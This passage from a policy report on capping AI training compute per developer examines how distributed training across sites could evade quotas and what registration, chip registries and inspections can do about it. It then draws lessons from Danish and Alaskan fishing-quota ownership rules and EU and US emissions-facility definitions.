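*Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The training took around 2.6×10^22 FLOP. The machines processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a group of H100s in one place. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a far bigger model on the network that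 had produced Covenant-72B, but no results appear to have come out by December.

### Large data centres joined by fibre

The leading companies have a different reason to spread their training, since they can't always get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run that would use spare capacity at 23 gas-fired power plants. The developer would build a data centre near each plant and link the centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Epoch AI judges this technically feasible.

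Such a network would not help a licensee stay under a site limit. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre can train a model with about 3×10^27 FLOP. The 23 sites would average around 430 megawatts, so each could perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in one run, thirteen times the example quota. A regulator would be very unlikely to miss a building of that size, and even one of them would put the licensee far over its limit.

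Some multi-site training is already ordinary practice. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model at more than one data centre. It also quotes an estimate that Microsoft has signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. SemiAnalysis describes a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away, with high-bandwidth fibre under construction.

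In November 2026, Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on power and cooling were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Smaller customers can also buy clusters that span data centres. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial service that joins two buildings 83 km apart and presents them to the customer as one cluster.

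These networks mostly rely on very fast private connections, but DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Douillard and colleagues also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run and added spare machines during training.

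These developments are a reason to avoid the words "site" and "cluster" in a quota's counting rule. The customer treats the two buildings 83 km apart as one cluster, while the local planning office treats them as two data centres. A law that allowed 10^26 FLOP per data centre would give the customer two quotas, and one that allowed 10^26 FLOP per cluster would invite disputes about how fast a connection must be for two clusters to count as one. Counting all of the licensee's training avoids both problems, but the count has to include rented machines and machines abroad. Otherwise, a developer could keep part of a run out of the count by moving it across a border.

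### Small sites on ordinary internet connections

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulates a developer that tries to avoid detection. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In the simulation, every site stays within that limit, the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the run may last about two years.

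The simulation estimates how much hardware the developer would have to buy to pass three thresholds: the treaty's 10^24 FLOP, the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. Rahman counts a threshold as passed when the run reaches it after subtracting the losses from distributing the work, so the raw number of operations is above the threshold. The equivalent compute is below it because that measure also accounts for the mismatch between the model's size and the amount of training.

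| Threshold passed | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Equivalent compute | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.6×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 78% |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 2.8×10^25 | 6.4×10^24 | 23% |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.5×10^26 | 2.1×10^25 | 8% |

Passing the first threshold is cheap and reduces the model's performance only slightly. At the top of the range, however, the developer performs 2.5×10^26 operations for a model that an ordinary run could match with about 2×10^25. Part of the loss comes from averaging the work of so many sites. The rest arises because small sites can't hold a large model, so the developer trains a small one on about 50 times as much text as would be efficient for its size. Rahman considers this penalty too harsh for moderate overtraining, which developers often choose because small models are cheaper to run, but overtraining by a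 factor of 50 is not moderate. The run would need about 235 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as the two-trillion-weight model in earlier examples.

Under a quota that counts every operation, training this way wastes most of the allowance. The largest run would use two and a half yearly quotas to produce a model equivalent to one trained with a fifth of a quota. Reaching 5×10^26 in equivalent compute at 8% efficiency would take about 6×10^27 operations, or sixty quotas, and efficiency would probably fall further at that scale.

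The penalty applies only to compute that the regulator sees, and such a network is meant to hide all of its compute. Even if it stays hidden, the network is a poor investment for a licensee. Over the two years of the simulated run, a developer with a quota of 10^26 FLOP a year can legally use 2×10^26 FLOP in a conventional data centre. The secret network would cost $3.8 billion and add the equivalent of another 2×10^25 FLOP, or about a tenth more.

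At Rahman's prices, the same money would buy about 75,000 installed H100s, which could perform around 1.9×10^27 FLOP in two years in a single building. That is roughly 90 times the compute a single site would need to train a model as good as the hidden network's. Most of the difference comes from the network's chips waiting for data. A regulator that found the sites and estimated their compute from chip-hours, assuming 40% of peak speed, would therefore record far more than the 2.5×10^26 operations they performed.

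A smaller quota makes the incentive much stronger. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP a year, the $1.6 million network would add about two thirds to the compute the developer could legally use in two years. Small hidden sites are therefore a much bigger threat to a treaty that almost stops training than to a quota near the thresholds in today's laws.

All the larger figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real test, used about 1/200 of the compute in the biggest scenario. More cautious assumptions about dividing one model among several sites reduce the equivalent compute at 2,000 sites by about half.

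The simulation also favors the evader by assuming that the developer has enough fresh data and that all sites finish each round together. But the methods are improving, and Covenant-72B compressed its messages almost ten times as much as Rahman's original default, with little apparent loss. The 8% efficiency could therefore easily be 4% or 15%, but even at 15% the hidden network would add less than a fifth to the licensee's legal compute.

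### Does distributed training defeat compute limits?

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that splitting training across sites could undermine compute thresholds. His main example is a rule that makes data centres identify customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. Anyone who wants to avoid such a rule can tell from its threshold exactly how small to make each piece of a training run. Ball thinks that three or four pieces might be enough, and that decentralized training is likely to progress because nearly everyone in AI research would gain from it. He thinks the most extreme version, in which millions of people lend their home computers, is unlikely.

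Ball wrote this after the veto of California's SB 1047 and listed several questions that were then open, such as whether a run could use machines with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since settled the first and Google's experiments the second, and both results support his prediction. His argument works well against a limit on each facility but is weaker against a limit on each developer's total, which fails only when a facility doesn't report.

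Epoch AI agrees that training over the internet could work at the scale of the largest models, but doubts that anyone will gather enough machines this decade. In December 2025, the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would take about five and a half years to catch up.

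Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as rough guides to how far decentralized training could grow. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model with about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, which would pay for an AI network capable of a 3×10^27 FLOP training run.

Decentralized training could exceed a fixed quota without catching up with the leading models, though. It needs to grow only about 200-fold from Covenant-72B to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would happen around the end of 2027 at 20-fold a year. Growth seems to be slower than that. At that pace, there would have been a run of more than 4×10^24 FLOP by December 2026, nine months after Covenant's announcement, but none appears to exist. A regulator shouldn't count on the slowdown lasting, particularly as the Bitcoin comparison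 suggests that money can attract far more hardware than goodwill does.

Transformer makes the most reassuring argument, based on who owns the chips. Compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of training the leading models, even by combining several sites. A government can watch those companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. Large sites and the construction work to lay fibre between them would also be hard to keep secret.

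This argument is convincing for the first kind of network, the gigawatt sites. It applies less to a quota of 10^26 FLOP, which only 8,000 H100s could use up in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 8,000 is about 0.05% of the total. Many more than a dozen companies can afford that many.

Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. The machines that generate the model's practice attempts need only a fairly recent copy of the weights and barely need to communicate with one another. INTELLECT-2, a decentralized project from 2025, spread this work over more than 800 machines and used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the weights. A quota that counted only operations that change the weights would miss 80% of the compute in such a run, and the uncounted compute would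 look much like serving customers. Drafters can fix this by counting the compute used to generate training attempts, wherever it happens.

### Registration and the memory limit

Every plan for finding hidden sites starts with a rule on which sites must register. The size threshold matters because a developer would rather hide a few medium-sized data centres than hundreds of tiny ones. President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A single cluster just under that size could do more than ten times the example quota in a year.

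The table shows what a developer could do with 8,000 unregistered H100s if each site stayed at the registration threshold. That many H100s would be enough for one extra compute quota a year. The efficiency figures are calculated from Epoch AI's rate of efficiency loss.

| Registration threshold | Sites needed | Efficiency | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8 | 67% | 6.7×10^25 |
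| 100 H100s | 80 | 43% | 4.3×10^25 |
| 16 H100s | 500 | 30% | 3.0×10^25 |

The last row is probably too favourable to the developer, because Epoch AI's rate ignores the limits on model size at small sites. In Rahman's simulation, 10^26 operations on sites of that size produce a model only as good as one trained with about 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 removes more than half of the developer's benefit, perhaps much more, and multiplies the number of buildings needed by more than sixty. It would also force many universities and small companies to register, even though 16 H100s can use only 0.2% of the quota in a year. A threshold of around 100 chips might be a reasonable compromise for a quota of 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for a smaller quota.

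The treaty's original definition covered small sites if they were "networked to perform workloads together", so hidden distributed training was already illegal, but it was hard to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an evader whose site was discovered could deny that it belonged to a larger network. The institute therefore added a second test, which also requires a site to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the original limit and still hold a large model. The new test reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.

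Estimates of the memory limit's effect differ. MIRI's April article says that it nearly doubles the cost of secretly training the most advanced models. Rahman's paper estimates an increase of about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model, from $31 million to about $46 million. Both give a fivefold increase in the number of sites. But the cheapest networks in Rahman's simulation for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already comply with the limit, so it would not raise their costs of $1.6 million and $3.8 billion. The limit is worth having because it is easy to write and makes some networks much larger, but a well-funded developer could pay the extra cost.

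Even the treaty's original definition would have covered Covenant-72B. Eight B200s are slightly more powerful than 16 H100s, so every participant's machine would have had to be registered. As chips get faster, a threshold fixed in H100s will cover smaller and smaller groups of machines, and the regulator will have to decide from time to time whether a single server should still be registered.

### Chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections

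A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and requires a report when someone sells, moves or scraps it. Rahman considers this one of the strongest measures against distributed evasion, since an inefficient network needs more chips than an ordinary data centre. It also lets the regulator track where chips went instead of what each site is doing. If a licensee bought 10,000 chips and its data centres contain 8,000, it has to account for the other 2,000.

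The registry has to be very complete. If 1% of the world's chips had been missing at the end of 2025, about 157,000 H100-equivalents would have been untracked, enough to use up almost twenty quotas a year. New chips could help by confirming their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 km away. Most existing chips can't confirm their location this way, and distributed training can combine old chips with new ones, so the gap would last for years.

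Whistleblower rewards would work with the chips already in use. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar scheme for chip export violations. Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting unauthorized training. A hidden network with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of producing a report in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 39% with 500 sites and less than 1% with eight, which is another reason to set the registration threshold low.

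Rewards probably suit a domestic quota better than they suit a treaty. Rahman rates them highly effective against private developers and much less so against governments, whose staff are harder for a foreign regulator to reach or protect. A licensee also has more to lose than an outsider, because it could lose the licence for its legal data centres as well as losing the hidden ones.

Inspections are useful mainly for following up such reports, since random visits would rarely find one small site among thousands of ordinary buildings. Rahman cites US and Russian nuclear inspections of each other's territory, 18 a year, as a precedent for a treaty. A national regulator could use a simpler system. It could make short-notice access to every owned or rented site a condition of the licence and compare the chips on the floor with the registry. If it suspected a hidden network, it should visit several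 sites on the same day. If it visited only one, the others could keep training without it and would have time to remove their records.

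## Splitting fishing quotas: Denmark's ownership limits and the Alaska pollock rule

A regulator that has found all the chips still has to decide which licensees to treat as one. Many fisheries authorities have faced the same question about boat owners for decades, because they give out tradable shares of the catch and limit how much one owner may hold. Denmark's limits failed for years, mainly because the ministry in charge didn't know who owned which shares. Two fisheries in Alaska have very different rules for counting part-owned firms toward an owner's limit.

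### Catch limits and ownership limits

The total allowable catch is the weight of a fish stock, such as North Sea herring, that all boats together may take in a year. Governments set it, usually on scientists' advice about how much fishing the stock can sustain. Under individual transferable quotas, each owner holds a percentage of the total and may sell that share or lease out the right to catch that year's fish. An owner with 2% of a 100,000-tonne total may catch 2,000 tonnes. If the government cuts the total to 80,000 tonnes, the same share allows 1,600 tonnes.

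Trading tends to concentrate quotas, since the most profitable boats can afford to buy out the others. Many governments therefore limit the share that one owner may hold, to leave room for smaller fishers and to stop anyone from dominating the market. Suppose the total quota is 100,000 tonnes, the limit is 10%, and an owner sets up three companies with 10% each. The owner now controls 30,000 tonnes, three times the limit, and everyone else is left with 70,000. The split defeats the limit on concentration, but it doesn't harm the fish stock because the total catch is still 100,000 tonnes.

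### How Denmark wrote its limits

Danish boats used to fish mostly on weekly or monthly rations, and no owner could combine the rations of two boats. In 2002 the Danish Parliament introduced tradable quotas for herring. The ministry extended them to mackerel and to industrial fish, which factories turn into oil and meal. Tradable quotas for cod, plaice, Norway lobster and other seafood followed in 2007. Danish law treats the quotas for herring, mackerel and industrial fish as one group (the herring group, for short) and the rest as another (the cod group).

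Parliament wanted a smaller fleet with better earnings, and it achieved both aims. The number of active commercial boats fell from 1,509 in 2001 to 544 in 2015. Parliament also wanted to keep the quotas from ending up with too few owners, but it never defined "too few" and left the limits to the ministry. *Beretning om kvotekoncentrationen i dansk fiskeri* (2017), a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, shows how few owners could have held the whole herring group under each version of the rules.

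| Period | Main limits | Fewest possible owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Four boats per owner | One person or company |
| 2005–2012 | Four boats per owner, 10% per boat | Three people or companies |
| 2012–2014 | 10% per boat, 10% per person for some stocks | Ten people, all in one company |
| 2014–2017 | 10% per person of the whole group | Ten people, all in one company |

From 2005, for example, an owner with four boats at 10% each could hold 40%, so three owners could hold the whole quota. The ministry regarded each change as a tightening. Rigsrevisionen agreed in principle but replied that any rule would have been tighter than the first one. The cod group had no working ceiling until 2012. Its shrimp quotas got a ceiling of 10% per person in 2016, when the ten largest owners already held at least 95% of each quota.

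The unit of measurement mattered as much as the percentage. From 2007, part of the fishing industry asked for a 15% limit per boat on herring and mackerel instead of 10%. The ministry refused, but in 2009 it agreed to apply the 10% to the combined tonnage of the herring group, which was far more generous. In 2017 Denmark's opening quotas for that group totaled about 917,000 tonnes, half of it sandeel, a small industrial fish. The North Sea herring quota was 82,745 tonnes, or 9% of the total, so one owner could have bought all of it and stayed within the limit. A compute quota that combined training with serving customers would have the same weakness, because a developer could use the whole allowance for training.

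Pooling also made each owner's percentage depend on the size of the stocks. Rigsrevisionen gives the example of a fisher who owns 15% of everything in the group except sandeel, and 10% of the group overall. If the sandeel quota drops to zero, the fisher has 15% of the group without buying anything.

In 2014 the ministry changed the calculation again, replacing Denmark's opening quotas with a three-year average of its final quotas, which include swaps with other countries. Final quotas are typically larger, so most owners' percentages probably fell on paper. Mackerel from western waters, which Danish fishers obtained through swaps, did not count. A fisher close to the limit could therefore swap fish that counted toward it for this mackerel. The ministry couldn't find any record of having considered these effects.

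From 2012 Denmark had no ownership limit for companies. The ministry argued that one would be pointless, since owners could divide a large company into several small ones and keep them all. That is a good objection to a limit on individual companies, but the usual answer is to count linked companies together. Iceland has done so since 1998. Its limits cover individuals, companies and groups of closely linked parties, defined by ownership and by direct or indirect control. The Danish ministry knew about the Icelandic rule but left it out of the review it gave to the political parties in 2016 because it considered the two countries' systems too different.

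### Partners, creditors and unknown owners

The simplest way to control more than the limit was to have partners. Two partners with 10% each could run one company with 20%, and the ministry would see two people who both complied. In 2016 the ten largest owners of the main North Sea mackerel quota legally held 80% of it through six companies.

Registered fishers had to own at least two thirds of a fishing company, but the company didn't have to tell the ministry who owned the rest. In 2012 the ministry did not fully know who owned roughly 10% of the Danish quota. It considered whether the unknown owners might include people close to the ownership limit, decided that the problem was minor, and did not recommend changing the law. By 2016 the share with unknown owners had fallen to 1.75%, which could still matter if it belonged to someone near the limit.

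Financing was harder to judge, because a fisher who lends another the money for a boat may gain a say in how the borrower uses the quota. In one case, the public business register listed one owner as holding all of a fishing company's shares and another company as holding all the votes. The shares were also pledged in a way that normally takes control away from the owner. The ministry had approved three changes in the company's ownership while the pledge was on record. When Rigsrevisionen raised the matter, the ministry asked the company's lawyer, who said the pledge was a mistake. The ministry looked no further. The police had already closed an investigation into the case, partly because the ministry had told them that nobody had broken the fisheries rules.

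Fishers also warned the ministry about straw men, people who own a quota in name while someone else decides how to use it. Rigsrevisionen found one possible sign of this in the accounts of a pool, an association whose members lease quota to one another. The accounts described some transfers as being between boats with the same owner, but the official ship register listed different owners. The pool explained that this was its standard label for transfers it collected no payment for. That may be true, but the pool's staff did not check who owned the boats, so they could not have noticed a straw man.

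### What the ministry did not check

In November 2015 the minister assured Parliament that the ministry's checks would expose anyone over the limit. Those checks relied on a register of boats that officials updated by hand from the owners' own forms. This register had no data link to the official ship register, and no rule fixed the date a sale took effect.

Rigsrevisionen obtained records of quota trades by twelve companies between 2012 and 2016 and compared the two registers. It found that some buyers were months late in reporting that they had taken over a boat, and until they did, the ministry credited the boat's quotas to the seller. In another case, the ministry had the wrong owner on file for almost two years. In addition, 115 entries for quota trades were signed by someone other than the owner on file. One fisher held a quota above the limit for more than three years, even though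 the excess was visible in figures the ministry had prepared for Parliament.

The English summary of Rigsrevisionen (2017) calls the ministry's registration of ownership "too affected by error to be useful". The auditors chose companies with large holdings and stopped when they saw how unreliable the records were, so they showed that owners could exceed the limits but not how many did.

The penalty was so mild that even a high chance of discovery would do little to deter owners from exceeding the limit. An owner over the limit had three months from when the ministry noticed to sell the surplus. Until then, the owner could fish it or lease it out, and in one case the improper income could have reached about 2 million kroner over 2015 and 2016.

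The ministry first told the auditors that the system generally worked well and that it should be wary of burdening everyone because of rumours about a few. After seeing the findings, it asked the police to investigate, commissioned an outside review and promised written procedures. Part of the problem was the workload, since officials registered about 10,000 quota trades a year, although only 119 boats landed 90% of the catch. A compute regulator would have far fewer licensees, and no trades to register if they couldn't trade their quotas.

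### The reforms and their results

All parties in Parliament agreed on new rules in November 2017. As Rigsrevisionen (2018) reports, these included ceilings for companies as well as for people and boats, and a 4% ceiling on the cod group as a whole. Anyone with more than 1% of the herring group could no longer own quotas in the cod group. Companies would have to disclose the last third of their owners, and fish from international swaps would count toward the ceilings.

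The most unusual reform dealt with loans. The existing rules already counted quotas over which an owner had a controlling influence, but officials had to prove the influence in each case, which they found difficult. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af fiskeriloven* (2018), a government bill, replaced this requirement with a presumption of influence. If one quota owner lends money to another, guarantees a debt or provides security for it, officials add a proportionate part of the borrower's quota to the lender's total, even if the lender's influence is purely hypothetical.

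The government planned to find the loans by making both lenders and borrowers report them, so that a loan declared by only one side would stand out. The bill gave inspectors access to business records without a court order and required banks and accountants, though not lawyers, to answer questions. The government intended to exempt ordinary bank loans and very small sums. It also left out leases, because fishers need them to cover unexpected catches, but the minister could add leases later without a new law.

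The loan rule took effect only in July 2021. By then, according to Rigsrevisionen (2021), the ministry had a team of auditors to check fishing companies and a computer system that listed every breach daily. Of three cases that had gone to the police, one was before the courts, one had led to charges and one had been dropped. Rigsrevisionen (2022) closed its file five years after the original report, once the ministry had set criteria for exemptions.

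In 2024 the fisheries agency had to explain to Parliament further errors in the calculations. On the corrected figures, owners exceeded the ceilings for individual stocks by fish worth about 22 million kroner, or 0.6% of the value of all Danish quotas.

Concentration had clearly risen before the reforms. The 16 largest owners' share of the herring group rose from 53% in 2012 to 67% in 2017, although the change of method in 2014 makes the comparison inexact. In the cod group, the ten largest owners of each quota held an average of 40% of it in 2011 and 47% in 2017. Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen's *Notat om udviklingen i kvotekoncentrationen i perioden 2021 til 2024* (2025), a memo from the fisheries agency, allows a comparison for later years. The table covers the herring group and leaves out quotas counted because of loans.

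| Size of holding | December 2021 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 5 owners with 34.2% | 3 owners with 22.3% |
| 2% or more, including the above | 14 owners with 64.2% | 17 owners with 67.7% |
| Less than 0.5% | 164 owners with 11.9% | 89 owners with 11.8% |
| All owners | 207 | 129 |

The very largest holdings shrank. One owner, who had 11.2% in 2021, had to sell the excess early in 2022. But the quotas seem to have gone mostly to other large owners, and the number of small owners fell by almost half. In the cod group, the four largest owners' share rose from 15.1% to 16.4% with loans included. The reforms probably restrained the biggest owners without reversing concentration. They may have slowed it, but nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened without the reforms.

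The loan rule raised the shares counted for lenders. In 2024 the agency attributed about 8.9% of the herring group to lenders, on top of what they owned. In the cod group it attributed 5.3%, nearly three quarters of it to a single person, who has until June 2028 to sell any excess. Because the agency counts these quotas for both the lender and the owner, the herring group's total comes to about 108%. This double counting is acceptable for checking each person against a ceiling, but the total does not measure the amount of fish.

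### Two Alaskan rules for part-owned firms

In the American Fisheries Act of 1998, Congress set the ownership rule for Alaska pollock, a Bering Sea whitefish. No person, company or other entity may harvest more than 17.5% of the pollock available to boats that target it. If one party owns or controls at least 10% of another, the law treats the two as the same entity and counts their whole catches together.

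The regulations also link two firms if a third party holds at least 10% of each. This covers sister companies, which the American export rule on affiliates did not cover. For indirect stakes, officials multiply the percentages along the chain. An investor with 40% of a firm that owns 20% of another holds 8% of the second firm, which is too little to link the investor to that second firm on ownership alone.

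In the Alaska halibut and sablefish fisheries, officials count toward a person's limit the quota they hold directly, plus a share of the quota held by any firm they partly own, in proportion to their stake. The limits are much lower than for pollock, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the quota depending on the fish and the area.

Suppose an investor owns 40% of a firm that holds 3% of a fishery. Under the pollock rule, the investor's count rises by the full 3%. Under the proportional rule, it rises by 0.4 × 3%, or 1.2%. Few halibut firms could hold as much as 3%, but using the same figure makes the rules easier to compare. The results for other stakes are as follows.

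| Investor's stake | Pollock rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 0.27% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 3% | 1.8% |

The pollock rule is harsh on passive investors because it counts all of a firm's fishing against anyone who owns 10% or more, and it counts nothing against anyone just below 10%. The proportional rule has no such jump, but it undercounts majority owners, who can direct all of a firm's fishing while only their share counts against them. Under that rule, an owner with 60% of several firms can control 1.67 times the limit. If two investors each own 40% of the firm, the pollock rule counts the firm's full 3% against each of them, whereas the proportional amounts never add up to more than the firm holds.

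If the 10% rule applied to AI, Microsoft would have to share one quota with OpenAI, and Google would have to share one with Anthropic, based on the stakes reported in 2025. Neither Alaskan percentage would do much to stop the developer in the running example, who could keep only 9% of each new firm and obtain the weights by contract.

### Loans, leases and supply contracts

Ownership percentages do not capture the control held by a lender with a veto, a firm that leases and runs a boat, or a fish processor that finances a boat in return for its whole catch. The pollock regulations therefore add a test of control. It covers, for instance, anyone with the authority to direct the owning firm's business, replace its chief executive or direct the boat's operation, and anyone who bears all the normal costs and risks of running the boat. A final clause covers anyone able to control the firm by any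 other means. This is broad enough for most contracts, but officials can apply it only to contracts they have seen.

The pollock limit also applies to fish harvested, so leasing quota from someone else doesn't help a firm that has reached 17.5%. Denmark limits ownership, so an owner at the ceiling can still lease more quota for the year. A compute quota resembles the pollock rule in that it limits use.

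Regulators in the halibut and sablefish fisheries restrict leasing more directly. Someone who holds quota for an ordinary catcher boat generally has to be on board when the crew catches the fish. Many of the original quota holders may hire a skipper instead, but in 2014 the National Marine Fisheries Service stopped them from using hired skippers for most quota they had bought since February 2010. A compute regulator has no equally simple rule to impose on developers who hold quota.

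Denmark's presumption about loans means officials do not have to prove influence. It is also crude, because it counts a modest loan between friends but not an exclusive supply contract without a loan. A compute rule would need to cover more than loans, since one developer might also give another cloud credits, lend it chips, or pay in advance for a finished model. A drafter could adapt the Danish rule by requiring both parties to report all such support between licensees, and by presuming control when the party that pays for the training also receives the weights. Ordinary cloud customers would not trigger the presumption, since they pay for their own training and keep the result.

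### Weighing fish and counting operations

Fisheries regulators have a great advantage because boats must bring their catch to port. Danish boats landed 517,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Stigning i danske fartøjers landinger i 2025* (2026), and each landing is a chance to weigh the fish and deduct them from a quota. The Danish ministry's failures concerned who owned the quotas, not how much the boats caught.

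Training compute has no equivalent of a port where the catch is counted, so the regulator has to meter the chips while they run. Counts at port also miss fish that crews throw back dead, and the European Union has gradually required boats to bring those ashore too. Failed training runs are roughly comparable to these discarded fish, and a meter on the chips would record them along with the successful runs.

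A computing operation happens only once, just as a fish is landed only once. But other firms can build on the weights that training produces, which has no counterpart in fishing. Counting the earlier training against each of those firms' quotas makes the total exceed the compute actually used, much as the Danish agency's loan rule brings the herring group's total to 108%.

Fishing quotas divide a fixed total catch, whereas per-developer compute quotas let total compute grow with each new licence. When the Danish ministry missed a link between two owners, other fishers lost a chance to buy quota, but the fleet caught no more herring. A compute regulator that failed for three years to notice that five licensees had one owner would have allowed 1.5×10^27 FLOP of training instead of 3×10^26. Ordering the owner to give up four licences would not undo that training, and the regulator would also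 have to decide what to do with the resulting models.

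## Splitting facilities under emissions rules: the EU, the United States and UN carbon credits

Splitting a factory can take part of its pollution out of the count, whereas splitting a fishing company changes who may catch the fish but not the fleet's total. Many emissions rules apply only to plants above a certain size, mainly because permits and monitoring for smaller ones would cost too much per tonne of pollution. The owner of a 30-megawatt plant therefore has a reason to present it as two 15-megawatt plants.

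A regulator therefore has to define what counts as one plant. The EU's emissions trading system bases the definition on technical connections between pieces of equipment. American air-pollution law bases it on industry, location and control, and a United Nations carbon-credit scheme used a short checklist. A compute regulator similarly needs to define what counts as one training run, particularly when firms with no common owner work on one model, because a rule about affiliates wouldn't cover them.

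### The EU threshold and the Granarolo case

Under the EU's emissions trading system, companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide their installations emit. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), as worded at the end of 2020, covers installations that burn fuel with a total rated thermal input above 20 megawatts (MW). Rated thermal input is the rate at which equipment can burn fuel, measured as heat.

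The directive adds together the boilers, turbines, engines and furnaces in an installation, so an owner gains nothing by replacing one 30 MW boiler with three 10 MW boilers. However, it leaves units below 3 MW out of the total, so ten boilers of 2.9 MW each could burn fuel at 29 MW and still count as zero. If other equipment takes the installation over the 20 MW threshold, its permit has to cover the small boilers too.

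Capacity is also added up only within a single installation, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide where an installation ends. Granarolo, an Italian dairy company, had a factory whose heating plant exceeded 20 MW. In 2013 it added a cogeneration unit, which produces both electricity and useful heat, with a capacity below 20 MW. In 2017 it sold the unit to the energy company E.ON and signed a 12-year contract to buy the energy. The unit stayed on the factory's site.

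Granarolo then asked the Italian authorities to remove the unit's emissions from its permit. The cogeneration unit would leave the trading system, but the factory would stay in because its heating plant exceeded the threshold by itself. If the heating plant had a capacity of 25 MW and the unit 15 MW (invented figures), the sale would cut the capacity covered by the rules from 40 MW to 25 MW, even though no equipment was shut down.

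The authorities refused, arguing that the unit and the factory still worked together as one installation and that the contract left Granarolo in charge. E.ON needed Granarolo's consent for works on the unit and had to compensate it if deliveries fell below a minimum. Granarolo could also buy the unit back. The authorities said that if such a sale were enough, companies could divide their sites until most small and medium-sized plants had left the system.

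The Court sided with Granarolo, subject to the Italian court's check of the facts. The judgment treats what counts as an installation and who operates it as separate questions. It is reprinted in a Danish case report, MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 29. april 2021, 5. afd., sag C-617/19, Granarolo* (2021).

Whether two pieces of equipment form one installation depends on physical facts, so a contract can't settle it. The Court compared the cogeneration unit with the heating plant because the heating plant was the only part of the factory large enough to come under the directive. The two would be one installation only if the unit's work was indispensable to the heating plant's and formed part of the same technical process. It was not enough that both supplied energy to the same factory. The heating plant could keep running if the cogeneration unit broke down or closed, so the Court treated them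 as two installations.

The contract did matter in deciding who operated the unit. E.ON owned it, could raise its output and sell electricity to the public grid, and could produce less if it paid the agreed compensation. Granarolo's consent rights and its option to buy the unit back did not let it set the level of emissions.

EU law forbids evasion through wholly artificial arrangements that have no economic reality and serve only to obtain an undue advantage. The Court saw no sign of such an arrangement, because E.ON ran a genuine energy business. It also held that the adding-up rule did not apply, since that rule covers equipment within one installation and E.ON had two.

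If contracts are irrelevant to the definition of an installation, the two units were probably separate installations even before the sale, when Granarolo owned both. An owner with two independent 15 MW units side by side could therefore argue that each is a separate installation and that both fall outside the system. National authorities can answer that the units share a technical process, but under this judgment they have to prove it from the pipes and controls.

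### "Adjacent" and "common control" in American law

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that can emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year generally needs an operating permit, which sets out its emission limits, monitoring and deadlines in one document. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts several pieces of equipment as one source if they meet all three of these conditions: they belong to the same industrial group, stand on "contiguous or adjacent" properties and are under common control. For the first condition, the agency uses broad two-digit industry codes, which rarely cause trouble, but the other two conditions have caused a great deal.

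Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and about a hundred wells that supplied it. The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year, and adding the sulphur dioxide from any one well would take it over the 100-ton limit. The wells were spread across 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. Summit owned the connecting pipelines but not the land in between.

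EPA decided that the plant and wells were adjacent because they were "truly interrelated". In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness and that the purpose of two facilities has no bearing on how near they are. It sent the case back for EPA to decide, based on distance, whether the plant and wells were adjacent.

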